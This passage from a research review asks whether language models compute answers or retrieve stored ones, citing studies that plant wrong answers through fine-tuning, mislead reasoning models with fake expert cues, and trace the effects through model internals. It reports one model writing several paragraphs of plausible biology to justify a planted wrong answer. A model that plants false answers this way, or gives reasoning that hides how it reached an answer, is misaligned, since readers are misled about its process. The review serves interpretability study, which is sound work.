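The model first learned to add, and by step 4,000 it gave the right answer to nearly all the corrupted problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced them almost perfectly while still adding new numbers correctly. This is the reverse of grokking, in which memorization comes first.

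Even after memorizing the errors, the model still worked out much of the correct sum before replacing it with the planted answer. The researchers read off a prediction after each layer, as in the copying study. One layer before the end, the prediction was the first digit of the right answer for about half of the corrupted problems and the first digit of the planted answer for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

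In the second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which required finding Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. For some questions, the researchers planted a random name as the answer. A model that only looked up this name would not need to identify Drew. But removing the information about the mentor from the activations also made the models worse at recalling the planted names, though less so than for names they had to work out.

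In the addition model, calculation and recall can share parts. One neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. After the model memorized this error, the neuron's activation on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall activation pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the activations from before memorization sharply reduced recall of the planted answers but barely harmed addition.

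These results make tests inside the model harder to interpret. Even when the final answer comes from storage, a correct intermediate value can be present, and removing it can change the answer. Researchers also need to check that the answer changes in the way the procedure predicts. The models here were small and answered without writing out any steps, though a network with 500 million parameters showed the same sequence of a correct sum followed by a planted one.

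### Two routes in reasoning models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, planted wrong answers in models that reason in writing before they answer. Using only questions that a model had answered correctly, they either fine-tuned the model to memorize a wrong answer or interrupted its reasoning with a misleading cue, such as a remark that a reliable expert suggests another option. In a third test they did both, using different wrong answers for the fine-tuning and the cue.

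The table shows how often the final answer followed each one, in percent, for 400 questions without answer options.

| Model | Planted answer only | Cue only | Both: followed the planted answer | Both: followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0 | 56.3 | 18.1 | 45.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 12.1 |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5 | 35.2 | 18.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 17.9 | 9.3 | 27.7 |

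Both the stored answer and the written reasoning could change the result in every model. The two R1 models, which had learned by imitating the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, were easier to mislead with a planted answer than the other two. Across a wider set of models, larger models and those trained by rewarding correct answers were better at resisting both kinds of interference.

Mathematics and logic were also more resistant to planted answers than other subjects. The planting had worked, since models that had to answer immediately gave the planted answer to 97.5% of the mathematics and logic questions in a check. When they reasoned first, they often recovered the right answer, which suggests that the written steps helped produce it.

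The cue in this experiment shows only that the text of the reasoning affects the answer, because following an expert's advice is not computation. Planting an answer shows that a model can retrieve it after being trained to, but not that the model retrieved its original answer. The cue and the planted answer also interact in ways that are hard to explain. In R1-Qwen-7B, adding a cue for a different answer raised the share of planted answers from 29.2% to 55.2%.

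Wang and colleagues located attention heads involved in the competition. In R1-Llama-8B, they selected the 5% of heads whose activations best predicted whether the model would give a planted answer to mathematics and logic questions. Replacing these heads' activations with those from the original model restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for random heads.

Sometimes a model wrote an argument for the answer it had memorized. R1-Qwen-7B originally placed the Krebs cycle in the correct part of the mitochondrion. After the researchers planted a different location, it wrote several paragraphs of biology supporting the wrong answer. Someone who read only the response could have thought that faulty reasoning had led the model to that answer.

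### Written reasoning can help a model remember

Written reasoning can also help a model retrieve a correct fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can answer with or without it, mostly on simple factual questions that need no deduction. Reasoning still made the models more likely to find the answer.

Extra processing seems to be one cause. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Repeating it never helped as much as real reasoning, and beyond a certain length accuracy began to fall.

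The other cause is that related facts help the model recall the answer. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of a model that could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but succeeded after listing the first nine. When the researchers gave a model only a short list of facts from its reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, it recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

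Visible steps therefore don't show by themselves that a model computed its answer. A better test is to change one of them. Suppose a model writes 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 8 = 192 before answering 24 × 18. If we change 192 to 182, a model that uses these steps should answer 422, unless it corrects the mistake, while a model that retrieved 432 without using the steps should still answer 432.

Reasoning can also make a model's accuracy depend less on how frequent a fact is, without replacing retrieval. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it when given the text that came before it on the page. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

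GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, with little difference between popular and obscure ones. But without reasoning, recall was often more than 25 percentage points higher for popular facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they otherwise could not, and the gains were largest for obscure facts and reversed questions. If accuracy depends less on frequency when a model reasons, the model may have started to compute answers, or it may just have become better at finding what it had stored.

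### What a mixture does to a frequency gradient

If a model can use both routes, its accuracy depends on how often each succeeds. Suppose it gives a stored answer whenever it can recall one, and otherwise computes:

accuracy = *r*(*f*) + (1 − *r*(*f*)) × *c*

Here *r*(*f*) is the chance of successful recall for a problem with training frequency *f*, and *c* is the accuracy of the computation. This is the earlier formula for the share of stored answers, except that the share now depends on frequency.

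The next table uses invented numbers. In every row, the chance of recall rises from 10% for rare problems to 90% for common ones, and only the quality of the computation differs between rows.

| Accuracy of computing (*c*) | Rare problems | Common problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 92% | 64 points |
| 80% | 82% | 98% | 16 points |
| 98% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

The gap is the difference in recall multiplied by (1 − *c*). All three models retrieve equally often, but the gap almost disappears in the model that computes well, because computation succeeds where recall fails. A small gap therefore does not show that a model rarely retrieves. A model with no stored answers could also match the first row, because *c* may itself rise with frequency. Its procedure would have to be right 28% of the time on rare problems and 92% on common ones.

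Removing the problem and all its copies from training separates these cases, because *r* falls to zero and only *c* remains. In terms of the formula, Feldman's score is

[*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*] − *c* = *r*(1 − *c*)

In the first of the two examples at the start, accuracy fell from 95% to 5% after removal, so *r* is 0.90 / 0.95, and the model retrieved the answer about 95% of the time. In the second, accuracy fell from 95% to 93%, so *r* is 0.02 / 0.07, or about 29%. The model could compute the answer nearly every time, but it may still have retrieved it in more than a quarter of cases. A low score shows what a model can do without the example, but is weaker evidence of which route it takes when both are available.

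A planted wrong answer avoids this problem because recall and computation then give different results, so *r* can be measured directly as how often the model gives the planted answer. The formula is only an approximation, because it assumes that recall and computation succeed or fail independently. In *Reason to Rote*, the model needed some intermediate results of the computation to recall what it had memorized.
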